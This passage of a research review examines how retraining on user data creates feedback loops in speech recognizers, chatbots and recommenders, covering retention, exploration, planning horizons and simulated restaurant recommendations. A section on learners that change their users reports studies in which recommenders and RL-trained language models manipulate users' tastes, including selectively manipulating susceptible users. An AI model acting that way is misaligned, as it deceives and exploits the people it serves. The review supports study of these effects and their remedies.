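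Without an experiment, usage logs would have made ads seem to drive away far more listeners. Goli and colleagues compared control-group listeners who happened to hear different numbers of ads. Each additional ad appeared to raise the share leaving by 1.4 points, or by 2.4 points after adjusting for age, area and earlier listening. These estimates are four and seven times the experimental result. One reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad, so people who listen for many hours run out of ads. This can make it look as if light listeners listen little because they hear many ads. Logs that show badly served users leaving more often could mislead in the same way.

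This evidence concerns ads, and people may react more strongly to errors. An ad is a nuisance in a service that otherwise works, whereas a speech recognizer that gets every fifth word wrong may be useless for dictation. In a Facebook experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), 1,810 users installed a browser extension that either hid 82% of ads or replaced personally targeted ads with untargeted ones. Hiding ads increased time on Facebook by only 6%, but removing the targeting sharply reduced ad clicks and long-run engagement, which suggests that the type of fault matters. Badly matched content is closer to what a poorly served group gets from a recommender, so the Pandora figures probably understate how such a group would react.

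### Users who stay but supply different data

Most of the listening Pandora lost was by people who kept using the service. Goli and colleagues attribute about 40% of the decline to listeners who stopped altogether, 42% to listening on fewer days and 18% to listening for less time on those days. For a service that learns from listening, counting only the people who leave would therefore miss more than half of the lost data.

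People may also keep using a service but stop reacting to what it shows them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google measured changes in search users' willingness to interact with ads over time. People who saw more ads became less likely to click on them, which is known as ads blindness. These and similar experiments led Google to halve the number of ads on mobile searches. The experiments measured clicks rather than return visits, so they provide little evidence about whether people leave. But a recommender that learns from clicks could have the same problem with a group that has learned to ignore its suggestions. The group would still be using the service, but its low click rate would make its members seem to want very little.

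Other speakers besides Liang and Wassink's participants also change how they talk to voice software. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied African Americans' experience of recognition errors and found that they adjusted their speech to be understood. AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024) reports later work by some of the same researchers, in which speakers of African American English changed their rate and pitch for voice technology. Halcyon Lawrence, a researcher in technical communication, described having to change her speech too in Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*.

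Adjusted speech also makes the recognizer look better than it is, because error rates don't measure the effort speakers put into being understood. Suppose the error rate is 5% for native speakers, while for non-native speakers it is 15% when they talk normally and 8% when they over-pronounce every word. If all non-native speakers over-pronounce, developers who check accuracy on recordings from the service will see a gap of 3 points instead of 10.

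People who have no alternative may neither leave nor cut back, so high retention is poor evidence that a group is satisfied. Facebook users' indifference to ads is similarly ambiguous, since they may not mind the ads or may have nowhere else to find their friends. In the retention model, a group with no alternative has an almost flat retention function, so it keeps its share of the data and its departures can't widen the gap. The gap can still stay large for years. In speech recognition, the group's recordings may even help to narrow it. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* cites a study in which training partly on recordings without human transcripts reduced the difference between the best- and worst-served speakers.

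### User populations that became more balanced

Women's share of ChatGPT's users grew, the opposite of the pattern in the shrinking-group models. OpenAI estimated that as many as 80% of users were male in the first weeks after its release, according to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names are typically masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Names are a crude guide to sex, but surveys show a similar trend. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 39% of American men and 28% of American women said in 2024 that they had used a chatbot. In February 2026, after Pew reworded the question, the figures were 50% and 47%.

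New arrivals can explain this without any change in retention. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, told Axios that the key was expanding use beyond early adopters. Suppose a service grows sevenfold and keeps all its early users, 37% of whom are women. If about 54.5% of the newcomers are women, women make up 52% of all users. The retention model assumes a constant number of arrivals from each group, which poorly describes a product still spreading through the population.

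The change is also a weak test of the theory because the figures don't indicate that ChatGPT served women worse. Men may have heard about it or tried it sooner. Language is a harder test, since Zhou and colleagues found worse answers for less fluent English, though in open-weight models rather than ChatGPT, and people who write in other languages may face gaps of their own. Yet *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (Southern, 2026) reports that most active users on ChatGPT's consumer plans now use languages other than English, with the fastest growth in Africa and Asia. A group can grow despite worse service if enough new people arrive, or if the service is still better than their alternatives. Chatbots also learn much of their language from text collected outside the service, so a group's share of users may have little effect on how well the next version serves it.

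Two groups with similar numbers of users can supply different amounts of data if one uses the system more often. Pew Research Center found that 27% of men and 20% of women use chatbots daily. If the population has equal numbers of men and women, women are about 48% of all users but only 43% of daily users. A developer who trains on user activity would get more data from men.

Some groups are scarce among users because they never started using the product. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults. Better answers alone would not reach the 30% of the older group who had heard nothing about chatbots. Even so, the age balance is shifting. The share of ChatGPT messages from users aged 35 and over rose by 5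 percentage points in a year, and by more than 10 in France and the Czech Republic, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's figures.

### Following a group through the whole loop

None of these studies follows a demographic group in a deployed service through the whole loop, from poor service to departures to their effect on later versions of the system. The speech tests measure accuracy but not whether the speakers keep using the software. The Pandora experiment measured leaving by age, but it varied ads rather than the quality of recommendations and did not examine how the departures affected later versions of the recommender. The ChatGPT figures combine arrivals and departures and don't measure how well each group was served.

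A direct test would randomly vary service quality within each group and follow people for at least a year. Developers would have to train a separate model on the data from each arm. If they trained one model on everybody's data, all the arms would get the same new version, and the comparison would not show any harm from the departures because that harm would be spread across every arm. Deliberately giving a minority worse service would be hard to justify, but developers could instead improve the service for a random half of the group.

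## What short-sighted learning gets wrong, and when planning ahead helps

Average-loss training favors whatever looks best for current users on current evidence, which can be short-sighted in two ways. First, the system may explore too little, settling on a choice before it has tried the alternatives. For example, a music service that makes a few bad guesses for older listeners might narrow what it plays them and never find out what else they would like. Second, the training horizon may be too short. A service might know exactly what older listeners like and still neglect them because its training objective includes this month's listening but not who will be listening next year.

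These problems need different solutions. Trying out more music would not make the service take future listeners into account, and a service that plans years ahead may still stop experimenting once something seems to work.

### Too little exploration

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The model acts as a consultant in an invented city. In each of 40 rounds, it sees one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It recommends one applicant and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. Each success earns a point. The 20 jobs fall into four types, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every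 job, but the model isn't told this. It learns only from the record of earlier rounds in the conversation, without retraining.

The main measure is a stratification index, which equals 2 minus the average entropy, in bits, of each group's hires across the four job types. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the types, and 2 if each group works in only one type. Random hiring scores about 0.25 rather than 0 because about ten hires per group rarely divide evenly.

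People who played the game scored 0.84. The leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39, which means they sorted the groups into different jobs more strongly. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, while Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to the human level, with 0.89 when it reasoned before answering. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors. When both answered without reasoning first, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku.

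For most models, the sorting seems to have arisen during play, because the jobs each group ended up in varied from run to run about as much as they did among people. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning may be an exception, because its pattern varied much less. Wu and colleagues also tested for initial leanings by offering each model 400 single vacancies with no history, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23. They consider this low because random hiring scores 0.25, but that benchmark comes from 40-round games. Random choice over 400 vacancies would score only about 0.02. Some of the most extreme sorting may therefore reflect associations the model already had with the invented names.

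The models had no incentive to stop sorting the groups, because every way of hiring earns 36 points out of 40 on average. Planning further ahead would not necessarily have helped, because a consultant whose Tufa doctors succeed nine times out of ten has little to gain by trying a Weki doctor. Failure encourages exploration, and most models sorted less when Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, especially if they reasoned first. Llama 4 Maverick's index was 0.31 with reasoning and 1.23 without. GPT-4o sorted least at the 10% rate, but its index returned to between 0.60 and 0.82 when success rates varied by job from 6% to 87%.

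The most effective change was a bonus of 1/(1 + *n*) points for each hire, where *n* is the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. Asking the models to be fair helped less, and making their output more random barely helped. With the bonus, almost all the models except Gemini sorted groups into job types less than random hiring would. The bonus rewards variety whether or not the groups are equal, so this result does not show that the models had learned they were. In a version of the game where each group really was better at one type of job, the same bonus lowered the success rate.

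In the game, a new applicant from every group appears in each round, so no group shrinks. This matters for the loop because it means a lasting disparity can begin even when groups are equal and nobody leaves. Unequal numbers can make the evidence even more lopsided. In simulations of screening job applicants, *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) found that a model without exploration learned much faster about changes in the quality of Asian and White applicants, because it already selected many of them. Targeted exploration is meant to correct this by trying more people from groups the system knows little about.

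### Planning for viewers and creators

A short horizon does most harm when today's choice affects what will be available tomorrow. Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, study services that connect viewers with providers, such as people who make videos. There are λ<sub>k</sub> viewers in group *k* and μ<sub>l</sub> providers in group *l*. The recommendation policy sets π<sub>k,l</sub>, the share of group *k*'s recommendations that go to provider group *l*. It determines how satisfied each group of viewers is and how much exposure each group of providers gets:

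s<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>l</sub> π<sub>k,l</sub> [b<sub>k,l</sub> + f<sub>k,l</sub>(μ<sub>l</sub>)]  and  e<sub>l</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k,l</sub> λ<sub>k</sub>.

Here b<sub>k,l</sub> is how well the providers' material suits the viewers. The function f<sub>k,l</sub> is the *population effect*, the extra quality that comes from having more providers to choose from. Each group then moves part of the way towards a target size:

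λ<sub>k,t+1</sub> = (1 − η) λ<sub>k,t</sub> + η T<sub>k</sub>(s<sub>k,t</sub>).

T<sub>k</sub> is the size at which the group would settle if its satisfaction stayed the same, and η, between 0 and 1, is how quickly it gets there. Providers follow the same rule, with exposure in place of satisfaction. More viewers therefore attract more providers, whose better material attracts more viewers. If η is small enough, the numbers always settle, though there may be several levels at which they can do so.

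A greedy policy maximizes the total satisfaction of current viewers, Σ<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub>. Suppose viewers get 6 points of satisfaction from a sports video, however many sports creators there are. They get only 4 from a cookery video because there are few cookery creators, but would get 8 if there were many. A greedy policy always recommends sports, so cookery creators get no exposure and their numbers never grow.

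Kiyohara and colleagues split a policy's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best fixed policy, into two parts. *Policy regret* is what the service loses by not making the greedy choice for its present population. *Population regret* is what it loses because its population differs from the one the best policy would have built. In the example, the greedy policy has no policy regret, but its long-run population regret is 8 − 6 = 2 points per recommendation. A service that recommends cookery while there are still few creators has a policy regret of 6 − 4 = 2 points, but builds a population that will serve viewers better later.

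Greedy choice is best when there are no population effects, or when they are linear and the same for every provider group. In the linear case, an extra provider improves each group's material by the same amount, so the group that viewers like best now remains the best one to promote. But the proof compares greedy choice only with mixtures of greedy and random choice, and when there are several viewer groups, its bounds are tight only if population effects are weak.

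Kiyohara and colleagues also argue that spreading exposure evenly can prevent outcomes in which some provider groups shrink while others thrive. Their theorem only partly supports this, because it gives a condition that is sufficient for stability but does not prove that outcomes failing the condition are unstable.

Their remedy is a look-ahead policy. For each way of allocating recommendations, the algorithm predicts the target populations that would result, then calculates how much satisfaction a greedy policy could achieve with those populations. It selects the allocation with the highest predicted total. Since this ignores any loss of satisfaction among current viewers, developers can blend it with the greedy policy, using a weight β that runs from 0 (fully greedy) to 1 (fully look-ahead).

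Kiyohara and colleagues simulated a service with 20 groups of viewers and 20 of providers. Over 200 rounds, the look-ahead policy produced more total satisfaction than the greedy policy, which lost providers. When the service started small, even random recommendations did better than greedy ones in the long run. Random recommendations kept the most providers, but the look-ahead policy satisfied viewers more because it gave exposure to providers they were likely to enjoy. However, the look-ahead policy used the true equations for how the populations would respond, which no real service has.

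The results were less dramatic with KuaiRec, a data set that records how much 1,411 viewers watched of 3,326 videos. After ten initial rounds of collecting data, the algorithm had to estimate how populations respond. Here the greedy policy beat random recommendations, and the look-ahead policy did about as well as the greedy one once results stabilized. All the blends did well, and the one with β = 0.6 did best. The viewers' tastes came from real data, but the groups' growth and decline were simulated.

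The groups in this experiment are clusters of viewers with similar tastes, not demographic groups. An age group or language community might be spread over many clusters, so the results don't show how planning would affect it. The objective also has no fairness requirement. It adds up satisfaction over all the viewers present, so a planner that maximizes it may or may not serve a small group well.

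### When a planner neglects the smaller group

Suppose a service can deploy one of two models. Model M retains 90% of group A and 60% of group B in each round, while model F retains 85% of A and 90% of B. In each round, 100 newcomers join group A and either 50 or 20 join group B. Each group's size again settles where departures equal arrivals, which for group A under M is 100/0.1 = 1,000. The table shows the results for both levels of group B arrivals.

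| Newcomers from B | Model | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | M | 1,000 | 125 | 1,125 |
| 50 | F | 667 | 500 | 1,167 |
| 20 | M | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |
| 20 | F | 667 | 200 | 867 |

A greedy learner deploys the model that will keep more of the present users. M keeps an extra 5% of group A and F keeps an extra 30% of group B, so the learner chooses M whenever A is more than six times as large as B. With 50 newcomers from B, A settles at eight times the size of B under M but only 1.3 times under F, so the learner stays with whichever model it already has.

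The initial greedy choice depends on the service's history. If both groups can join from the first day, it is F, given the initial 100 and 50 newcomers. If the service already has 1,000 members of group A when it opens to group B, the greedy choice is M and stays M, because B never grows large enough to change it.

The number of users settles at 1,167 under F and 1,125 under M, so a planner that compares these totals would choose F. But switching from M to F reduces the total at first, because group A shrinks faster than group B grows. The total falls to about 1,093 in the fifth and sixth rounds and does not regain its old level until the 17th. The later gains do not make up for the accumulated loss until the 34th round. If the service retrains monthly, this takes nearly three years, so a planner with a horizon of one or two years would stay with M.

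The planner also needs accurate estimates. If F retained 89% of group B instead of 90%, it would settle at 1,121 users and M would be the better choice. Ordinary usage logs greatly overstated the effect of ads at Pandora, so a planner that learned retention from such logs could easily choose the wrong model.

If 20 people from group B arrive in each round, the planner chooses M and B shrinks. Planning can then be worse for the smaller group than short-sighted learning. A greedy learner that already had F would keep it, because group A would be only 3.3 times as large as B. A planner would replace F with M. The service would then have more users than before by the sixth round, but group B would eventually fall from 200 members to 50. The planner chooses F only if at least 45 people from B arrive in each round. Planning therefore protects a small group only when that group contributes enough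 to the total, or when developers also set a minimum standard for each group, as constrained reinforcement learning allows.

### Learners that gain by changing their users

A planner that switches from F to M does better by giving up users who are hard to retain. A far-sighted learner might also attract people who are easy to serve, or make existing users easier to serve. Krueger and colleagues studied whether learners might do this even when their designers intended them to be myopic. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. For a myopic learner, the incentive to alter its user base is normally hidden, but changing the training method can reveal it.

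Researchers tested population-based training, in which developers train many copies of a learner at once and, at regular intervals, replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Even if each copy learns only from its current result, this selection favours copies whose earlier choices happened to make their later task easier.

In one test, a learner chooses in each round whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should therefore never cooperate, and ordinary algorithms almost never did. Learners trained with population-based training often cooperated when populations were large and replacement was frequent.

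Even without selection, a one-round horizon did not guarantee myopic behaviour. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only when Krueger and colleagues chose a favourable starting point. Because the algorithm usually repeated its previous action, it tended to receive the reward for cooperating in one round while cooperating again in the next, and so it overestimated the value of cooperating.

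Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each type's loyalty determines how often its members visit. Showing readers an article changes their loyalty according to their interest in it, and increases their interest in similar articles. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, each in its own copy of the service. In half the trials, population-based training also replaced the least accurate recommenders every ten steps.

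Selection sped up both the improvement in accuracy and the changes in the mix of readers and their interests. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained with selection had changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The audience typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built these changes into the simulation, and that the finding is the extra change selection caused. Unlike the retention model, the simulation has no separate flow of newcomers.

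Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through the copies of the environment. A learner that makes its present environment easier then leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the news simulation. They think the copies became too different, so what worked best in one was no longer best in the next.

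Later studies have mostly examined how recommenders change people's preferences rather than which people stay. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, objected that population-based training does not represent the methods recommenders use, and tested Q-learning instead. Their recommender gave each simulated user 30 recommendations, drawn from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Seeing material from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own. The algorithm learned to identify which side a user was on, then show them opposing articles that they rarely clicked on, and finally collect clicks on articles from their own side. It did this for every type of user except the centrist.

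*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared long-horizon reinforcement learning with a myopic recommender on simulated users whose tastes could change. The long-horizon system achieved more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, but its recommendations scored worse when judged by the users' original tastes, −0.08 against 1.99. The myopic recommender pushed users' tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so a short horizon reduces this kind of influence without removing it. The simulation was designed so that changing users' tastes would increase engagement, which may not hold for every real service.

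This kind of influence can also be selective. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on simulated users' reactions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the others appropriately.

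One remedy is to penalize changes in users' tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues trained a long-horizon recommender to score well by users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Its score by the original tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, but engagement fell to 5.28, below what the myopic recommender had achieved. The method also requires a model that predicts how users' tastes will change.

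Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead remove the reward for changing people. Their method scores each recommendation as if users' preferences developed the way they would under a default policy, such as random recommendations. The learner then gets no credit for clicks it gains by altering preferences. When they reran Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the method reduced preference drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused a little, because simulated readers grow more interested in whatever they see. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end. Farquhar and colleagues point out that context swapping weakens the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it, because each learner periodically returns to the same copy of the service.

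Their method deliberately left changes in loyalty alone, since they consider it acceptable for a service to build loyalty by serving people well. But when a group shrinks, loyalty is what changes. Developers could apply the same method to the user base, so that the learner got no credit for changing who its users are. It would then have no incentive to drive people away, but also none to keep them. In the example of M and F, a learner that treated the present mix of users as fixed would be the greedy learner again, and a service that had settled on M would never switch to F.

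## Recommender systems

A recommender learns mostly from people's reactions to the items it selected for them. Developers can therefore have plenty of data from a group and still misjudge its tastes, because the recommender never showed its members what they would have liked best. This problem is in addition to the shortage of data that follows when members leave.

### From predicted clicks to the next model

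The loop starts when the system predicts how likely a user is to engage with an item. In the usual design, which De Pasquale and colleagues describe, it learns a score *s*(*u*, *i*, *c*) for user *u*, item *i* and context *c*, such as time of day or type of device. In matrix factorization, an older method whose basic idea is still used in today's neural networks, each user has a list of numbers *p<sub>u</sub>* and each item has a list *q<sub>i</sub>*, typically 20 to 100 numbers long. The model multiplies each number in the user's list by the matching number in the item's list, then adds the results to get the score. One pair of numbers might represent how much a viewer likes comedy and how funny a film is, but the model learns the numbers from past behaviour, and developers don't assign these meanings.

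Group differences enter at this first step. Training to minimise average loss uses the available parameters to fit behaviour across all users, so the model may capture little of a taste that only a small group shares. It also has little data on members who have clicked on few items. De Pasquale and colleagues note that models trained on usage logs can systematically underestimate the value of items associated with minority users, niche interests or creators who have had little exposure.

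The service then shows the highest-scoring items in order, and this ranking can turn a small difference in appeal into a large difference in clicks, even when every prediction is correct. Suppose 10% of viewers who see video A click on it, compared with 9% of those who see video B. The recommender puts A first and B second for 1,000 viewers. If all of them see A but only half see B, A gets 100 clicks and B gets 45.

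These clicks become training data. A developer who trained on the raw counts would conclude that viewers like B less than half as much as A. Dividing by the number of people who looked at each video would correct the mistake, since 45 out of 500 is again 9%. But services often don't know who looked, so a missing click can mean that someone disliked a video or never noticed it. And no correction of this kind works for a video that the service never showed. If B appeals mainly to a small group, that group will see it less often after retraining, and the next log will contain even less evidence that they like it.

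Reinforcement learning could in principle account for these later effects, but companies that use it in production limit it to a narrow component, such as the search suggestions on Taobao's home page. All the simulations in this section model repeated retraining instead.

### Five feedback loops

A recommendation can affect later recommendations in several ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five types of feedback loop, according to the part of the process that the decision changes. Pagan and colleagues checked the classification against 27 papers on feedback in automated decisions and illustrated each loop with a simulated recommender.

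The simulation has a single item, such as a video, and 1,000 users in two groups of about equal size. Each user's interest in the item is a number between 0 and 1. The recommender predicts that interest from past clicks, recommends the item if the prediction exceeds 0.5, and retrains after every round. Average interest is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2, except in the test of the feature loop, where both averages are 0.5.

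| Loop | What the decision changes | How it works in the simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the service | Users who get no recommendation leave | Group 2 falls from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | What people are like | A recommendation raises interest, and its absence lowers it | Interest becomes very high in group 1 and very low in group 2 |
| Feature | What the system has on record about people | New clicks update records that understate group 2's interest | The error in the records disappears |
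| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The system learns only from users who got a recommendation | Predictions become accurate quickly for group 1 and much later for group 2 |
| Outcome | The result that the system tries to predict | A recommendation itself makes a click more likely | Predictions overstate group 1's interest by about 0.2 and understate group 2's by as much |

Of the three loops, only the sampling loop makes groups shrink. In the model loop, the recommender is like a lender that sees repayments only on the loans it made, and this can disadvantage a group even if all its members stay. The individual loop changes people's tastes, so a recommender may represent a group's tastes accurately and still be responsible for them.

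Feedback can also reduce errors. In the feature loop, the recommender started with records that understated group 2's interest by 0.2, and fresh clicks corrected them. The model loop eventually corrected itself too, but only because noise in the records occasionally made a few members of group 2 look interested enough to get a recommendation. Their reactions gave the system the evidence it lacked. More precise records of past clicks would have prevented this unplanned exploration.

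These loops often operate together. A viewer who gets poor suggestions may click less, become less interested in the subject and finally leave.

### When newcomers resemble current users

De Pasquale and colleagues give a simpler version of the sampling loop, with 495 users in group 1 and 505 in group 2. In each round, members of group 1 have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation and members of group 2 have a 50% chance. Anyone who doesn't get one leaves, and a newcomer takes their place. Newcomers tend to resemble current users, perhaps because people invite their friends, so the probability that a newcomer belongs to group 1 equals that group's share of users.

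After one round, the members of group 1 who stayed make up 0.4*p* of all users. The people who left make up 0.6*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), and a share *p* of their replacements belong to group 1. The new share is therefore

0.4*p* + *p*[0.6*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)] = *p* − 0.1*p*(1 − *p*).

The factor of 0.1 is the difference between the two groups' chances of a recommendation. Group 1's share falls from 49.5% to 26% after 10 rounds, 11% after 20 and about 4% after 30. It would shrink almost as fast if it began with exactly half of the users.

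The recommender in this example does not learn. Members of group 1 have a 40% chance of a recommendation in both the first round and the thirtieth, so the gap in service stays at ten percentage points while the group almost disappears. The example shows how a population can become lopsided, but it does not show disparity amplification.

Group 1's share keeps falling towards zero because newcomers join in the same proportions as existing users. If each group instead supplied half the newcomers in every round, as with the constant arrivals in the retention model, group 1 would settle at 45%. Even a few newcomers who arrive independently of the current mix are enough to keep the share above zero. If nine in ten newcomers match the current mix and the tenth is equally likely to come from either group, group 1 settles at about 20%.

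The outcome also depends on whether everyone runs the same risk of leaving in every round. Suppose the recommender always serves the same 40% of people in group 1 and the same 50% in group 2. The others leave after one round, and departures stop once only served users remain. Group 1 then settles at about 43% of users, even though newcomers still copy the existing mix. The simulation by Pagan and colleagues works similarly. Each user's interest stays the same and those with high interest keep getting recommendations, so group 2 levels off at 89 users instead of disappearing. Group 2 loses far more members than group 1 does in the simpler example because the simulated groups' interests differ so much.

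A real service probably lies between these cases, because long-standing users are less likely to leave than newcomers, but some still do. Newcomers also don't always resemble current users, as the rise in women's share of ChatGPT's users suggests. A forecast for a particular service would therefore need separate figures for who joins and who leaves.

### Simulations based on real behaviour

Researchers have simulated recommender feedback for years, partly because platforms rarely share the data needed to study it directly. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two influential early studies. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) found, using simulated users, that feedback makes users' behaviour more alike without making recommendations more useful. Mansoury and colleagues (2020) found that it makes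 popular items more popular.

Newer simulations start from records of real people. Weng and colleagues simulate restaurant recommendations in four US metropolitan areas. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates shopping and music recommendations. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) studies recommenders that use large language models. The table compares their designs with the simulation by Pagan and colleagues. Its last column shows whether the researchers also ran the same recommender without retraining, which is the most direct way to tell how much of an effect is due to retraining.

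| Study | Users | Retraining | Could users leave? | Groups | Compared with a model trained once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pagan and colleagues | 1,000 invented users | After every round | Yes | Two invented groups | No |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners | Monthly for two years | No | None | No |
| Park and colleagues | 1,143 film viewers, 31,445 Amazon book users and 9,102 Yelp users | Five periods | No | Clusters that the researchers found in the model's representation of users | No |
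| Weng and colleagues | 4,000 residents each of Boston, San Francisco and Detroit, and 8,000 of Chicago | Weekly for about three years | No | Income quartiles, judged by home neighbourhood | Yes |

The three newer simulations fix each person's activity at the level in the real records. The recommender affects what people choose but not how often they choose, so nobody can leave the service or use it less. These simulations can therefore show how retraining affects people who stay, but not how it affects retention. Kiyohara and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, let the numbers of viewers and video makers shrink.

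### Effects on users

Researchers have long disagreed about whether recommenders narrow what people consume. Several studies found a "diversity paradox", where each person consumes a wider range of items while the population as a whole concentrates on fewer. Weng and colleagues point out that a randomized experiment on Spotify found the reverse.

Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the paradox comes largely from comparing simulations only at their end. They tested eight recommenders and varied the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all of it. After two years, Last.fm listeners who relied more on recommendations spread their listening more evenly than those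 who relied on them less. On Amazon, the difference was small. But within each simulation, individual consumption became more concentrated month by month. A higher adoption rate made people's consumption more varied at the start but did not stop this trend.

Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop, but their design doesn't establish that. They found the decline at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where users ignore the recommender completely. Their model of independent choices may be part of the cause. Simulated users drew 40% of their options from items popular with everyone and 40% from their own past favourites, and the simulation updated both lists as it ran. People who choose this way might narrow their consumption even without a recommender.

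Narrower consumption does not necessarily mean worse service, since someone who keeps buying the coffee they like may be satisfied. A fairness analysis would need to test whether some groups lose access to things they want. Both data sets record users' age and gender, which would have allowed a comparison between groups, but the reported results are averages over all users.

Language models can also add invented information to the training data. Park and colleagues tested a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a profile of each user from their past choices. They compared the profiles with what 5,400 users of the film-rating site MovieLens had reported about themselves. The model got gender wrong for 25% of users, age for 74% and occupation for 93%. It described many of them as film critics, which isn't one of the site's occupation categories.

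The model's gender errors exaggerated the male majority among MovieLens users, and the share of profiles it labelled male rose from 85.9% to 86.8% over the five periods. Park and colleagues call this rise amplification, but it is less than one percentage point, which is small compared with the initial error. Such profiles might lead the recommender to treat many women as men, and they would mislead a developer who used the inferred labels to check whether the service treats women fairly. Park and colleagues didn't measure whether women got worse recommendations.

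In another system they tested, a language model chose the recommendations itself. By the last period, its internal representation of users had split into two clusters, and the distance between their centres had grown from 3.73 to 9.29. A conventional recommender showed little or no separation. The two clusters had watched nearly the same mix of genres, so the split didn't reflect different tastes. Park and colleagues suspect that the system was reacting to its own earlier output. For 86% to 92% of users, the past item the model weighted most was one it had recommended rather than one the user had chosen.

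In these runs, users accepted every recommendation. When Park and colleagues made half of the new data real choices, that figure fell to between 45% and 65%. With this mix, recall on MovieLens (the share of users' actual choices that the system recommended) improved by 24% over the five periods, whereas it had fallen by up to 6% when all the new data came from recommendations. Keeping some independent choices in the data therefore seems to protect accuracy, although the recommending model was small and old by current standards.

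Weng and colleagues offer the strongest evidence on retraining, and the only evidence here about a recognized social group. They used phone location records from October 2016 to March 2017 and kept the timing and length of each person's trips. The recommender chose only where people ate, from places within a realistic distance that still had room. The effect on users that they measured was income segregation. If τ<sub>iq</sub> is the share of person *i*'s exposure at restaurants that comes from income quartile *q*, their index is

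S<sub>i</sub> = (2/3) Σ<sub>q</sub> |τ<sub>iq</sub> − 1/4|.

The measure is 0 for someone who encounters all four quartiles equally and 1 for someone who encounters only one. The researchers compared four main algorithms, which rank restaurants by criteria such as a person's own past visits and the visits of people who go to similar places. The table gives their results for Boston. Accuracy is higher when the places people actually went appear near the top of the list. The last two columns show the share of restaurants that no simulated resident visited in the preceding three months.

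| Ranking based on | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation | Unvisited, weekly retraining | Unvisited, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| Similar restaurants | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| Similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% | 19.3% |
| Everyone's usual next stop | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% | 12.0% |

The actual average segregation of Boston residents was 0.291. The most accurate algorithm raised it by 21%, because it sent people back to familiar places and so to familiar company. In the other three areas the increase was 15% to 20%, and in all four, retraining caused about three-quarters of it. But retraining lowered segregation under the algorithm based on similar people and the one based on everyone's next stop. Feedback thus strengthened each algorithm's tendency to raise or lower segregation.

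Weng and colleagues stress that the most accurate algorithm further segregated the lowest income quartile, which was already the most segregated. In Boston, that quartile's segregation index rose from 0.360 to 0.413. However, the highest quartile's index rose by more, from 0.256 to 0.322, and the same was true in the other three areas. The feedback loop therefore harmed both quartiles without amplifying the disparity between them, which narrowed slightly. Each quartile also had the same number of residents, so the study couldn't test whether a group suffers from supplying little data.

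### Effects on creators and businesses

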